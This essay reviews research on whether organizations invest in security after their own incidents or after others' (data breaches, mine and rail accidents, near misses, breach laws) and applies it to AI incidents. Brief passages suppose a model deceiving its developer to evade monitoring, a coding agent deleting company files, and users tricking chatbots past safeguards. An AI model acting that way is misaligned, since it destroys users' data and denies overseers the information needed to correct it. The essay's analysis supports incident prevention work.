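The music store responds to an attack by blocking the route the attacker used. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* studies a defender with a fixed budget, so protecting one route better means taking money from another. An attack follows a route through the system, for example from a web server to the database behind it. Spending money on a route makes it more expensive for attackers to use but never closes it. Attackers see how the defender has divided the budget before they choose a route. The defender starts out knowing nothing about the routes or the attackers' aims, and learns which route an attacker took only after the attack.

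The algorithm counts the attacks on each route and gives the route a weight, which determines its share of the budget. If all routes are equally hard to defend, every recorded attack multiplies a route's weight by 1 + √(2 ln n / t), where n is the number of routes attackers have used so far and t is the round number. The defender therefore reacts strongly to attacks at first and less as it gains experience. With ten known routes, an attack multiplies the weight by about 1.68 in round 10 but only 1.07 in round 1,000.

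The paper compares this reactive defender with one who knows the whole system in advance and picks the best fixed defense. Whatever the attackers do, the paper's formula limits how much more they can profit on average against the reactive defender, and this limit shrinks as the rounds go on. For a system of ten equally hard routes, the limit is 67% of the defender's budget after 10 rounds, 14% after 100 and about 1% after 10,000.

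The guarantee depends on not overreacting to the latest attack. If a building has two doors and its guard always moves to the one a burglar used last, a burglar who notices this can alternate between the doors and never meet the guard. The algorithm avoids this problem by taking all past attacks into account. Companies that fix only the last weakness attacked do not get the guarantee, which may be part of why reactive investment had no detectable effect in the hospital study.

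A reactive defender can beat a proactive one that has misjudged the attackers. If a system has ten equally exposed targets and only one is valuable to attackers, a proactive defender who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which target is valuable and moves the budget to it.

Another reason to spend more after an attack is that attacks tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends Gordon and Loeb's model so that each attack raises the chance of more, an effect that fades over time. In one simulation, an attack during a quiet period raises the rate of further attacks by a third. Spending that rises after attacks does significantly better in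 the model than a fixed plan.

In this model, a blocked attack is as much of a warning as a successful one, so whether the attack succeeded does not affect the decision. A company could follow the best policy by responding to near misses, without suffering an incident first. The case for reacting to attacks therefore gives weaker support to waiting until one causes harm.

### When the store should stop waiting

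All of these results assume losses that the defender can survive. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, partly because their model assumes a company cares only about the average outcome. A company facing ruin would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin.

Changing a single number in the music store example is enough to reverse the answer. Keep the uncertainty at 1 and the attacker's gain at $25,000, so that the same attacks remain profitable, but let the store's own loss per attack rise. Compared with buying twelve defenses once, starting with nine saves about $3,200 per round and raises the share of rounds with an attack by 3.7 percentage points. The saving covers the extra losses only while an attack costs less than about $87,000. If an attack costs $100,000, the extra attacks cost $3,700 per round and waiting no longer pays. If an attack destroys the whole $1 million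 asset, they cost $37,000 per round, and the store may not exist in the next round to add the missing defense. (With losses this high, the store could do better than either plan by buying twelve at the start and still adding more after an attack.)

When others bear part of the loss, waiting can be cheaper for the store but more expensive overall. Suppose an attack costs the store $25,000 and its customers another $75,000. By the same arithmetic, the store is still about $2,300 per round better off waiting, but the store and its customers together are about $500 worse off. Böhme and Moore say that their model leaves out such public costs and that governments may need to correct for them. Companies seem to ignore them too. In interviews by Gordon and colleagues, executives who make security decisions gave little or no thought to costs that fall on others.

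*Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that counting outsiders' losses also raises Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending, to 37% of the combined expected losses of the company and outsiders. Once outsiders lose more than about 1.7 times as much as the company does, the ceiling exceeds the company's entire expected loss. Spending that much could make sense for society, but no company would do it out of self-interest alone. Krutilla and colleagues cite two earlier studies according to which outside losses of this size are likely in practice.

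Waiting also needs more rounds to work. In the ten-route example, the guarantee is almost useless after 10 attacks and strong after 10,000. A company that expects one serious attack per decade will not last long enough to benefit from it.

Finally, the defender has to detect the attack, work out which weakness made it possible and be able to move money there quickly. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* therefore advises companies to buy monitoring tools and build a testing lab so they can roll out fixes fast. A company needs both safeguards before it is attacked, so even a purely reactive strategy requires some spending in advance.

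### Common AI faults and rare disasters

None of these models is about AI, but their assumptions fit many everyday AI faults fairly well. A customer service chatbot that misstates a refund policy will probably do so many times. Each mistake costs little, the company can find it in the chat records, and changing the chatbot's instructions is cheap. Trying to predict every wrong answer before launch would cost far more than correcting the common ones as they appear. But the company has to keep and read the records, and it has a good reason to do so only if it bears the cost of the mistakes. If customers lose the refund and never complain, the company loses nothing and may not learn of the mistake.

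People also constantly try to trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers, and this repetition suits a defender who reacts to attacks. But one successful trick reveals less than a break-in through a known entry point. A developer can block the exact wording and still be vulnerable to many variations, so fixing each one separately is close to the overreaction that the guarantee rules out. Studying what the tricks have in common should work better.

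A coding agent that deletes a company's files is an intermediate case. If the company has a recent backup, it loses an afternoon and learns which permissions to remove, but otherwise it may lose its business. The backup is therefore worth buying in advance, even for a company that intends to learn everything else from experience, because it keeps the loss small enough to learn from. Limits on an agent's permissions and on how many customers get a new feature at once also keep losses small.

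Almost every assumption that favors waiting for an attack fails for rare and severe AI incidents. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would be outside the organization, and there might be no later chance to apply the lesson. The weak point might also not be visible, since the harm could appear months later and far from the conversation that contributed to it. A model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring would hide the information the developer needs to fix weaknesses after an incident.

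Moving resources after an attack may also be impossible. A developer can take just hours to change a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot add a safeguard to copies of a publicly released model that other people have already downloaded.

Such incidents are very uncertain. For the music store, that would be a reason to buy little protection in advance, because its loss was only $25,000. When the possible loss is enormous and irreversible, the same uncertainty is a reason to invest in getting information early, through testing and close study of near misses, because waiting to learn from an attack risks suffering that loss.

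## Companies whose competitors were hacked

When hackers break into a company, its competitors can learn about the threat without suffering the loss. If they then improve their safeguards, organizations do not need to suffer an incident themselves before they invest.

According to *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* (Garg, 2020), the breach that Equifax announced in September 2017 prompted Fair Isaac, another credit scoring company, to hire a new chief information officer and spend more on cybersecurity. Fair Isaac's chief executive stressed that the breach had not compromised the company's own operations.

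Fair Isaac had unusually strong reasons to respond because the victim was in the same business and the breach was enormous. Fair Isaac's customers and investors were probably asking whether it would be next, so a public promise to spend more was also good publicity. The example does not show how much more Fair Isaac spent or whether it would have hired a new information chief anyway.

A competitor's breach may also come too late to serve as a warning, or companies may ignore it. Home Depot was breached in 2014, a year after Target, another retailer.

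### Fewer weaknesses in financial controls

*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) looked for a more general pattern in companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep financial reports accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. A "material weakness" is a flaw in these controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts has a reasonable chance of going unnoticed. US listed companies must disclose any they find.

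After data breaches at similar companies, unbreached companies had fewer material weaknesses in their controls. Ashraf controlled for characteristics of each company that change over time and outsiders cannot observe, because a company might have been improving its controls anyway, for instance under a more careful finance chief. The result also held when counting only weaknesses in information technology. The strength of the link varied with the breach, the company and its board, so some companies seem to learn more from a competitor's breach than others.

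Material weaknesses are only a rough proxy for investment in security. KPMG's review of the weaknesses that companies reported in 2025 includes slow handling of departed employees' access rights, which is a security problem, and incorrect inventory valuation, which usually is not. Even the technology weaknesses concern systems that affect the financial statements. A company could fix all its weaknesses and leave its customer database exposed, or spend heavily on protecting that database without changing its count of weaknesses.

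The measure also misses improvements at companies that already have a clean record, because a company with no internal weaknesses cannot reduce the number further. *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Security* (Zhang, 2022) reports an average of 0.48 internal weaknesses per company per year in a sample of more than 4,000 US companies, so more than half of the yearly records must have shown none.

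Ashraf also found that after a breach at a similar company, unbreached companies were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management. This is closer to a safeguard than Ashraf's other result, because an executive costs money and may have the authority to delay a risky project, though the appointment can also be symbolic. According to a white paper from Macquarie University (2022), companies also change how they govern risk after an attack on a peer.

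Some of this learning may depend on people who have been through a breach at another company. Garg cites a 2018 study by Nordlund, who found that when directors of a breached company also sit on the boards of companies that have had no incident, those companies monitor security risks more closely.

### Saving money for a breach

Garg studied breaches announced between 2005 and 2017 and found that attacked companies raised their cash holdings from 23% to 26.87% of their assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is an extra $38.7 million in cash. The increase lasted up to three years.

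Companies that had not been attacked also increased their cash holdings after an attack on a company in their industry, a company headquartered within 100 miles of their own headquarters, or a major customer.

A company that responds to a competitor's breach only by saving cash is preparing to absorb the loss from a breach, not to prevent one. The cash can pay for lawyers, replace lost sales and fund settlements, such as the $18.5 million that Target paid to settle with 47 states. This makes a breach less dangerous for the company, but criminals would still have its customers' records.

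Saving may still be a step towards buying safeguards, because a company that takes the wait-and-see approach needs money available to act quickly.

One of Garg's results is hard to explain as learning. When hackers breached a company's unlisted subsidiary, the parent company did not increase its cash holdings, but similar companies did. The parent should know more about the breach than those companies and has more reason to worry about its cost. Perhaps investors put pressure on the whole industry, or the similar companies were saving more for an unrelated reason, since companies in general had been building up cash over time.

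### Fewer details for investors

Companies tended to tell investors less about their own security after a competitor was breached, according to *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms' Cybersecurity Disclosures* (D'Arcy and Basoglu, 2022). The researchers counted security terms such as "data breach" and "encryption" in the reports that US listed companies file within days of an important event. The sample covered 381 companies from 2005 to 2018.

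The average company used about two such terms a year. It used about 0.64 more in a year when it was breached itself, and 0.08 fewer for each breach at another company in its industry, so eight competitors' breaches would offset one of its own. There were three competitors' breaches in an average year, which corresponds to about 0.24 fewer terms, or 12%.

The pattern reversed when outsiders also breached the company itself, with each competitor's breach associated with about 0.06 more terms. A breach from inside, such as an employee stealing or accidentally exposing data, did not reverse the pattern.

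D'Arcy and Basoglu suggest that unbreached companies keep quiet about security just after a competitor's breach because discussing it may lead investors to suspect that they have the same problem. But a company that outsiders have also breached has to reassure its own investors, and the public may partly excuse it because an attack from outside seems less within its control.

The evidence for the basic effect is fairly weak. When D'Arcy and Basoglu split the data at the end of 2011, the year the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks, the reduction was not statistically significant in either period. All 381 companies also had a breach at some point in the study, so the results provide little evidence about companies that were never breached. Fewer words do not necessarily mean weaker security, since a company could write less while doubling its security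 budget.

Zhang examined the risk sections of annual reports from 2011 to 2017 and found that they became longer but less informative. Each additional breach at a peer made a company's discussion of cyber risk about 1% longer and its wording slightly more like everyone else's, by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Zhang attributes this to managers becoming more worried that specific details could help attackers or alarm investors. Companies that already had more security products were less likely to become vague, possibly because they had something good to report.

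The two studies define competitors differently. D'Arcy and Basoglu used broad industry codes, which can put a credit bureau in the same group as an advertising agency. Zhang used a narrower measure based on how similarly companies describe their products. Both results could be correct, since a company can avoid the subject in prompt reports and add standard warnings to its annual report. Either way, investors and other companies learn less about how a typical company protects itself.

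### When a competitor's breach is good for business

A breach can send customers to competitors. Jeong, Lee and Lim (2019), in *Information security breaches and IT security investments*, tested whether investors expect this, using 118 breaches and 98 announcements of security investments from 2010 to 2017. They used an event study, which estimates from past prices how a share normally moves with the market and attributes any unusual movement around an announcement to that announcement. When hackers breached one company, its competitors' shares tended to gain.

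It is unclear whether a rival's breach should lead a company to invest more in security. If the breach brings the company new customers, it immediately gains revenue, and security may seem less urgent. But those customers could leave just as easily if the company were breached next, which is a reason to invest.

The size of the victim's loss also matters. Bana and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which breached companies' shares fell by only about 0.3% more than expected, and only briefly, except in a few catastrophic cases. They also cite a survey in which 11% of respondents stopped dealing with a company after a breach. A careful competitor might therefore conclude that most breaches cost the victim little. That conclusion would accurately reflect other companies' experience, and it would weaken the case for buying safeguards, even if the breaches seriously harmed customers.

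A breach at one company can also make similar companies less attractive to investors. NC State's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts* describes an experiment in which some participants saw a breach as an advantage for the company's rivals, but this "contagion effect" was stronger on average. Pennington, one of the researchers, concludes that companies benefit from voluntarily disclosing how they manage cyber risks. If so, the companies that said less after competitors' breaches may have misjudged their investors.

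The share-price study and the experiment may disagree because they measured different things. Share prices combine the effects of lost trust and new customers, while participants in an experiment judge the information that researchers give them. Whether competitors gain or lose probably also depends on what the companies have in common. If several companies build products on the same AI model and the model proves faulty, customers have reason to doubt all of them. If the fault was one company's bad instructions to the model, its competitors are more likely to gain.

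Jeong, Lee and Lim also found that competitors' shares gained when a company announced an investment in security. They interpret this as a sign that investors expect one company's protection to make the whole network safer. If investors are right, a company benefits from its competitors' security spending, which gives it a reason to spend less itself.

### Copying what other companies buy

Security managers may copy their competitors' purchases whether or not anyone has been hacked. D'Arcy and Basoglu cite two studies, from 2015 and 2021, for the claim that companies closely monitor their industry peers when making strategic technology decisions. Copying peers could spread safeguards to companies that have had no incident, but it could also spread poor choices if managers buy a tool because it is common rather than because it addresses their own weaknesses.

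Companies may watch their competitors without copying them, and there is much less evidence about what they actually buy. D'Arcy and Basoglu say they are not arguing that companies imitate each other. In the ransomware study by Hajizada and colleagues, victims extended their core protection, but the unhacked companies matched to them apparently did not. This gives some reason to doubt that companies copy what hacked competitors buy after an attack. The unhacked companies may not have known about those purchases, since companies rarely publish lists of their security products.

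### Comparing the two kinds of experience

D'Arcy and Basoglu counted security terms in what companies told investors after both kinds of breach, so the two effects can be compared directly. A company's own breach had about eight times the effect of a competitor's, in the opposite direction. But the count reflects what companies disclosed and does not show how much they learned from either kind of breach.

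No study compares how a company's own breach and another company's breach affect its security staffing. Bana and colleagues measured job advertisements after a company's own breach, while Ashraf measured whether companies had a security expert in top management after another company's breach. A company can hire security analysts without changing its top management, so the two results cannot show which kind of breach has the larger effect.

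Learning from competitors could also lead studies to underestimate the effects on victims. The hiring study compared 1,435 breached companies with 87,628 with no recorded breach. Most of the unbreached companies were not close competitors of any particular victim, so the error is probably minor. It could be larger in the ransomware study, where every comparison company came from a victim's own narrow industry.

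These studies also lack the most important comparison, between security spending after a company's own breach and after a competitor's, because none of them measured how much unbreached companies spent. Jeong, Lee and Lim cite an estimate by the research company Gartner that worldwide security spending grew by 7.9% in 2014 and 8.2% in 2015, after the Target breach. But the totals do not show how much of that growth came from companies learning from Target, because they include the victims' own spending and security budgets were already rising in nearly every industry.

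## Accidents in railroads, mines and rocket launches, and how long the lessons last

Researchers have used decades of accident records from mines, railroads and rocket programs to compare what organizations learn from their own accidents with what they learn from accidents elsewhere. The records usually show how often accidents happened but not what organizations spent to prevent them, so if accidents become rarer after a disaster, the reason may be new equipment, more careful use of the old equipment, or luck.

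### What one mine's disaster teaches the others

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample contained 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*. A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, but it lowered the chance at any other US mine by only 2.5% to 3%.

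The 85% reduction from direct experience is about thirty times as large as the 2.5% reduction from other mines' disasters, but it applies to very few mines. Madsen says that a given mine has a fatal accident only once every 250 years, so the 85% reduction would have to last about 300 years to prevent one accident. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction at every mine prevents about one a year. If both estimates are right, almost all the accidents that a disaster prevents would have happened at other mines.

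The 85% figure is probably based on very few repeat accidents. If the mines were typical, chance would produce seven or eight repeat accidents within two years across the whole sample, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, which would raise both numbers, but they would still be small.

Some of the improvement at other mines may have come from government regulation. The effect there grew stronger three or four years after an accident, which BYU News attributes to tighter rules. Madsen could not tell from his data how mines learned, but he guesses that deaths elsewhere remind people how dangerous mining is, so they pay more attention to the safety procedures they already have. That would make mines safer without much new spending.

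### Railroads that learned more from other railroads

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analyzed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its "aspiration level", roughly the rate its managers would consider acceptable given its own past and its peers' results. When a railroad's rate moved away from that level, it benefited less from its own accidents and more from other railroads' accidents. Baum and Dahlin attribute this to companies refining what they already do when their results are ordinary and searching more widely when their results are unusual.

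*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the same industry and years, found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. Much of this learning depended on outside agencies, which investigated particular accidents and recommended changes, or looked for patterns across many accidents and wrote new regulations. A company that reads about a competitor's data breach usually has no outside investigator to explain what went wrong and recommend changes.

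Companies also invested more in preventing accidents when an accident got more press attention, according to a 2011 study by Desai cited in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a research review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018). One example was a railroad laying new track. This is one of the few findings in the accident literature about spending itself, and it agrees with evidence that heavy media coverage leads breached companies to look for more security staff.

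Organizations may also learn more easily from others' failures because they are less defensive about them. In a study of heart surgeons that Dahlin and colleagues review, surgeons' own successes improved their later results more than their own failures did, but their colleagues' failures also helped considerably. The reviewers suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on bad luck and their colleagues' failures on what the colleagues had done. Executives are also tempted to blame bad luck when their own company has just had an accident.

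### Banks that nearly failed

When a bank fails outright, usually only other banks can learn from it. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, tested whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after failures and near-failures at other banks and at thrifts, which are savings institutions that mainly make home loans. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own geographic market improved its chances more than distant ones did. Near-failures of other banks helped more than outright failures, while failures and near-failures of thrifts had similar effects.

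Dahlin and colleagues explain that people forget a failed bank after it disappears, but they can still see how a bank that almost failed recovered. This suggests a general problem with learning from others, which *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* examines. Most of the organizations anyone can observe are survivors. If ten companies skip security testing and three of them go bankrupt after a breach, someone who enters the industry a few years later sees seven healthy companies that skip testing.

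### A statistical problem with learning from failure

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) compared what organizations learn from failure with what they learn from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study used more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record, and success did not bring similar gains.

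A flaw in the usual method could produce this result even if nobody learned anything. The method predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Suppose a company's rockets fail at launches 30 and 50. Each failure comes when the count of past successes is at its highest so far, so the regression estimates that past successes raise the risk of failure. To fit the average failure rate, it then estimates that past failures lower the risk.

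*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates the problem with random data in which no learning takes place. The standard regression still shows strong and statistically significant learning from failure. The same regression on US liver transplant records also shows learning, but only about half as much as in the random data. A better test is whether a patient's death within a day of surgery makes the hospital's next transplant safer. It did not, and if anything, the next patient was more likely to die.

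The paper lists both the rocket study and Baum and Dahlin's railroad study among those that used similar methods, but says that differences in their design may reduce the problem. It does not list the coal study. The surgeon study also used a similar method, but it found that surgeons learned more from their own successes, and the flaw tends to produce the opposite result. The rocket result is the most suspect because it shows the same pattern that random data would.

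### How organizations forget

The safety gain at a coal mine after a fatal accident began to fade after two years and was gone after about five. Madsen had expected people to remember for longer. One likely reason is that 37% of mine employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, 40% of the workers who were there for the accident remain after two years and 10% after five. New hires probably leave sooner than veterans, so the real percentages may be somewhat higher. Workers who leave may take the lesson to another mine, but the mine that had the accident loses it.

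Rocket organizations seem to forget more slowly. strategy+business reports that after one year they kept 89% of what they learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they learned from a success. If they kept forgetting at the same rate, they would still have more than half of the knowledge from a failure after five years. These numbers come from the same suspect kind of regression, but the slower forgetting has a plausible explanation. Engineers can redesign a faulty part, and the new part stays in the rocket after they leave, whereas a mine that responds to an accident by telling everyone to be careful depends on people remembering why.

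The same distinction may apply to security. Two to three years after the attacks, the ransomware victims that Hajizada and colleagues studied still had broader protection than similar companies. This may be because installed software is easier to keep than vigilance, though a company can keep a tool installed after its staff have stopped reading the alerts.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, tracked both the serious errors and the behavior of companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). An error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a new boxed warning on a label, or a refusal by the Food and Drug Administration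 to approve a drug. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles about new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time.

Learning may not explain the whole shift. The regulator may have demanded more tests, and a company that has just lost a product may have less money to invent new ones. Refusals also don't fit the definition of an incident well, because the regulator stopped the drug before it reached the market.

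Haunschild and colleagues argue that companies swing between safety and other goals because they can't give both their full attention. Polidoro says that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can excel at both. The pressures that pull a company away from safety include staff turnover, reorganizations, new executives, impatient investors and a long period without serious errors. The last of these is a problem for safe companies. In Liu and Triantis's simulation (*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*), companies that emphasize safety have fewer errors and therefore learn less from them.

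### Floods and hurricanes that nearby people escaped

A response that fades may reflect salience rather than learning. Salience is psychologists' term for the way a vivid or recent event attracts attention, and people tend to overestimate the risk of anything that comes to mind easily. To separate salience from learning, researchers need memorable events that contain almost no new information, and natural disasters come close to that.

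Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used 18 years of US flood insurance records covering 643 major flood disasters. The number of policies per person in flooded communities rose by up to 9%, then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect the effect. Most communities already had decades of flood history and detailed public maps of flood risk, and the government did not raise the price of insurance after a flood, so one more flood should have had little effect on whether people bought insurance.

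People who had only seen a flood on the local news also bought insurance. In unflooded communities in the same television market, the increase was one third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. A town with 1,000 policies would gain about 90 after its own flood and about 30 after a flood on the news. The response did not depend on how far away the flood was. It also did not depend on whether the flooded community had a flood history similar to their own, which is hard to explain if people were using the news to work out their own risk.

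Gallagher considers two main explanations for the decline: residents may forget past floods, or newcomers may never have known about them. Insurance returned to normal faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers play a part, but the results are also consistent with salience alone.

Company managers behave in a similar way. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) studied US companies that were near a hurricane but not hit by it. These companies increased their cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets compared with companies further away, or about $15 million on average. The increase built up over a year and disappeared over the next. When it peaked, the companies were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings.

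Dessaint and Matray argue that real learning would fade much more slowly. Suppose five hurricanes have hit an area in 100 years, so managers put the yearly risk at 5%. A sixth in the next year raises their estimate to 5.9%. After two years without a hurricane it is still 5.8%, and it takes 19 such years to return to 5%. But the companies' extra cash was gone after 21 months. Companies also responded only to the first and second hurricanes nearby. US companies in earthquake zones built up cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could hardly have disrupted their local economy.

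They also make a less convincing comparison, noting that the extra $15 million roughly equals the average loss in market value of a company hit by a hurricane ($14 million), although the chance of being hit is only 6%. But a company doesn't spend its cash reserve by holding it, and a reserve has to be about as large as the loss it is meant to cover. Managers' failure to keep the reserve is better evidence of a mistake.

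Professional investors show the same bias. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers close to a disaster avoided shares from the disaster zone more than distant managers did because the disaster was more salient to them, rather than because they had better information.

These studies cast some doubt on whether companies learn from the hacking of competitors. Garg found that companies increased their cash holdings after a breach at another company within 100 miles. Hackers can attack from anywhere, so a victim's location does little to predict who will be attacked next, and salience seems a better explanation than learning. A breach at a company that uses the same software is more relevant, because the intruders may try the same method again.

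Salience can still improve decisions when people start with too little protection. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of US properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. A homeowner who buys a policy because of a frightening news report may be making the right decision for a poor reason, but the policy lapses once the fear fades.

### Near misses and false reassurance

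In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers judge a near miss as a success and then feel safer. In one of their experiments, everyone received the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group accepted more risk, even though chance had played a part in avoiding harm.

In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only minimally. In 2003, the same kind of event led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. A special commission then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's explanation that NASA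 investigated less after the Atlantis flight because it considered that flight a success.

Airlines do better, but only with some near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that US airlines improved after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines took fire on board and ice on the wings seriously because both had caused accidents before. They paid less attention when a plane rolled on the runway when it should have been stationary, because this had not yet caused an accident. Still, Madsen thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does.

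A bank close to collapse has usually lost a great deal of money, so its near-failure is more like an incident than a lucky escape, and the bank study is less encouraging than it seems. In coal mining, even a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal accident at the same mine by only 7%, and only for a year.

Whether people learn from a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

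An AI company can read a near miss as a success or as a warning. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a customer's database and fails. If a limit on its permissions stopped it, the attempt is some evidence that the safeguard works, and also evidence that the agent is dangerous without it. If the agent misspelled the database's name, the company was lucky and has no reason to feel safer. Someone has to investigate to tell these cases apart, and a company has little reason to do so if it treats the event as a success.

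AI developers are also less able than airlines to recognize a dangerous near miss. An airline can compare an event with many past crashes, but AI has had few disasters, so more of its near misses will look harmless. Frequent near misses can also come to seem normal. Kroll, Smart and colleagues recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the rubber seals that failed on the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that obscured such warnings the "normalization of deviance".

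### How far AI meets the conditions for learning from others

An accident at one organization is relevant to others that use the same technology. Thousands of companies build AI products on the same few models, so a fault that one of them discovers may affect all the others. But they give the models different instructions, data and permissions, and experience from one setting can mislead in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company that adopts a model because it worked safely in someone else's product could make a similar mistake.

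Public investigations are much less developed in AI than in rail. Public databases of AI incidents depend on media reports and submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues found, so other companies may learn that something went wrong without learning why. If a company publishes its own account, that may not help either. Dahlin and colleagues cite a re-examination of industrial accidents which found that operators had caused only 30% to 40% of them, although 70% to 80% had originally been attributed to operator error. An AI company could similarly blame a user for misusing its product.

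Organizations can also learn more easily from others' accidents when the cause is clear, as it is in some AI failures. Kroll and colleagues describe a US healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on healthcare for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Any company can apply that lesson by checking what its model's training data really measures. But Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because of how the components and the people using them interact. Another company may then have no single fault to fix. They add that the hazards behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand, so better information would not have been enough to prevent them.

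AI may resemble hospitals more than railroads because its failures can be hard to detect. Dahlin and colleagues report that the risk of train accidents fell by 70% over about 25 years, while hospitals made little or no progress in reducing harmful errors. A derailment is obvious, but a medical error may not be, since a patient can die after the right treatment or recover after the wrong one. Staff who fear blame also often don't report their mistakes. Likewise, a chatbot can give a thousand people the same dangerous advice and harm only the one who follows it. The company may never hear about that person, and the other 999 conversations will look like successes.

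## US laws that make companies report breaches

Companies usually prefer to keep their breaches quiet, but every US state has a breach notification law, which requires companies to tell people when an intruder may have obtained their personal data. Lawmakers also hoped that mandatory reporting would make breaches more expensive, so that companies would buy safeguards before a breach happened.

### From California to every state

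California passed the first of these laws in 2002. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) reports that the bill was already before the legislature when hackers broke into a data center that held information about state officials, including legislators. The data center's managers waited two months to tell the people affected. Once they did, the bill passed quickly, with no votes against it, so lawmakers too seem to have moved faster after an incident of their own.

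California's law took effect in 2003, and other states used it as a template. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists ten states with laws dating from 2005, 14 more from 2006, and a total of 42 states and the District of Columbia by the end of 2009. Alabama and South Dakota came last, in 2018. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) describes a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that held billions of consumer records, as the turning point for the states that followed California.

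Wisconsin has had a breach-reporting law since 2006, but Alabama had none until 2018, so researchers can compare how breaches changed in the two states between those years. Because dozens of states adopted laws in different years, a single national event, such as a new kind of attack, is unlikely to explain all the differences.

But each law protects a state's residents, wherever the company is based. An Alabama retailer with customers in California has had to comply with California's law since 2003, so Alabama's 2018 law probably changed little for it. Comparisons between states therefore tend to miss the laws' effect on national companies, which hold much of the data.

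### How reporting could lead to safeguards

Laws that make companies report breaches are meant to push them to spend more on security. A company that reports a breach could lose money if customers leave or sue, or if investors sell their shares. Other companies would then spend more on security to avoid a breach, either because they saw that loss or because they know they would have to report a breach too. California's legislators meant to shame companies with poor security. Vaaler and Greenwood describe a longer-term hope for a "market" in data privacy, in which customers know which companies protect their data well and choose accordingly.

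The laws are also meant to help people protect themselves. A person who knows that a thief has their data can watch their bank account and sign up for credit monitoring. This can reduce identity theft even if no company improves its security, so a fall in identity theft is weak evidence that the laws led companies to invest in security.

These laws can fail when a company does not notice a breach, and a company that does notice one may hide it. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites research finding that managers under-report attacks because they have an incentive to withhold bad news. A company that does report usually has some choice about when, and could wait for a day when bigger news will reduce coverage of the breach. Media attention seems to push breached companies to hire security staff, so less coverage might also weaken the company's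 response.

### Customers who kept shopping at Home Depot

In 2014, hackers stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, whose managers had turned down requests for security software. The company appears not to have known about the theft until a journalist reported it on September 2. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers then shopped elsewhere.

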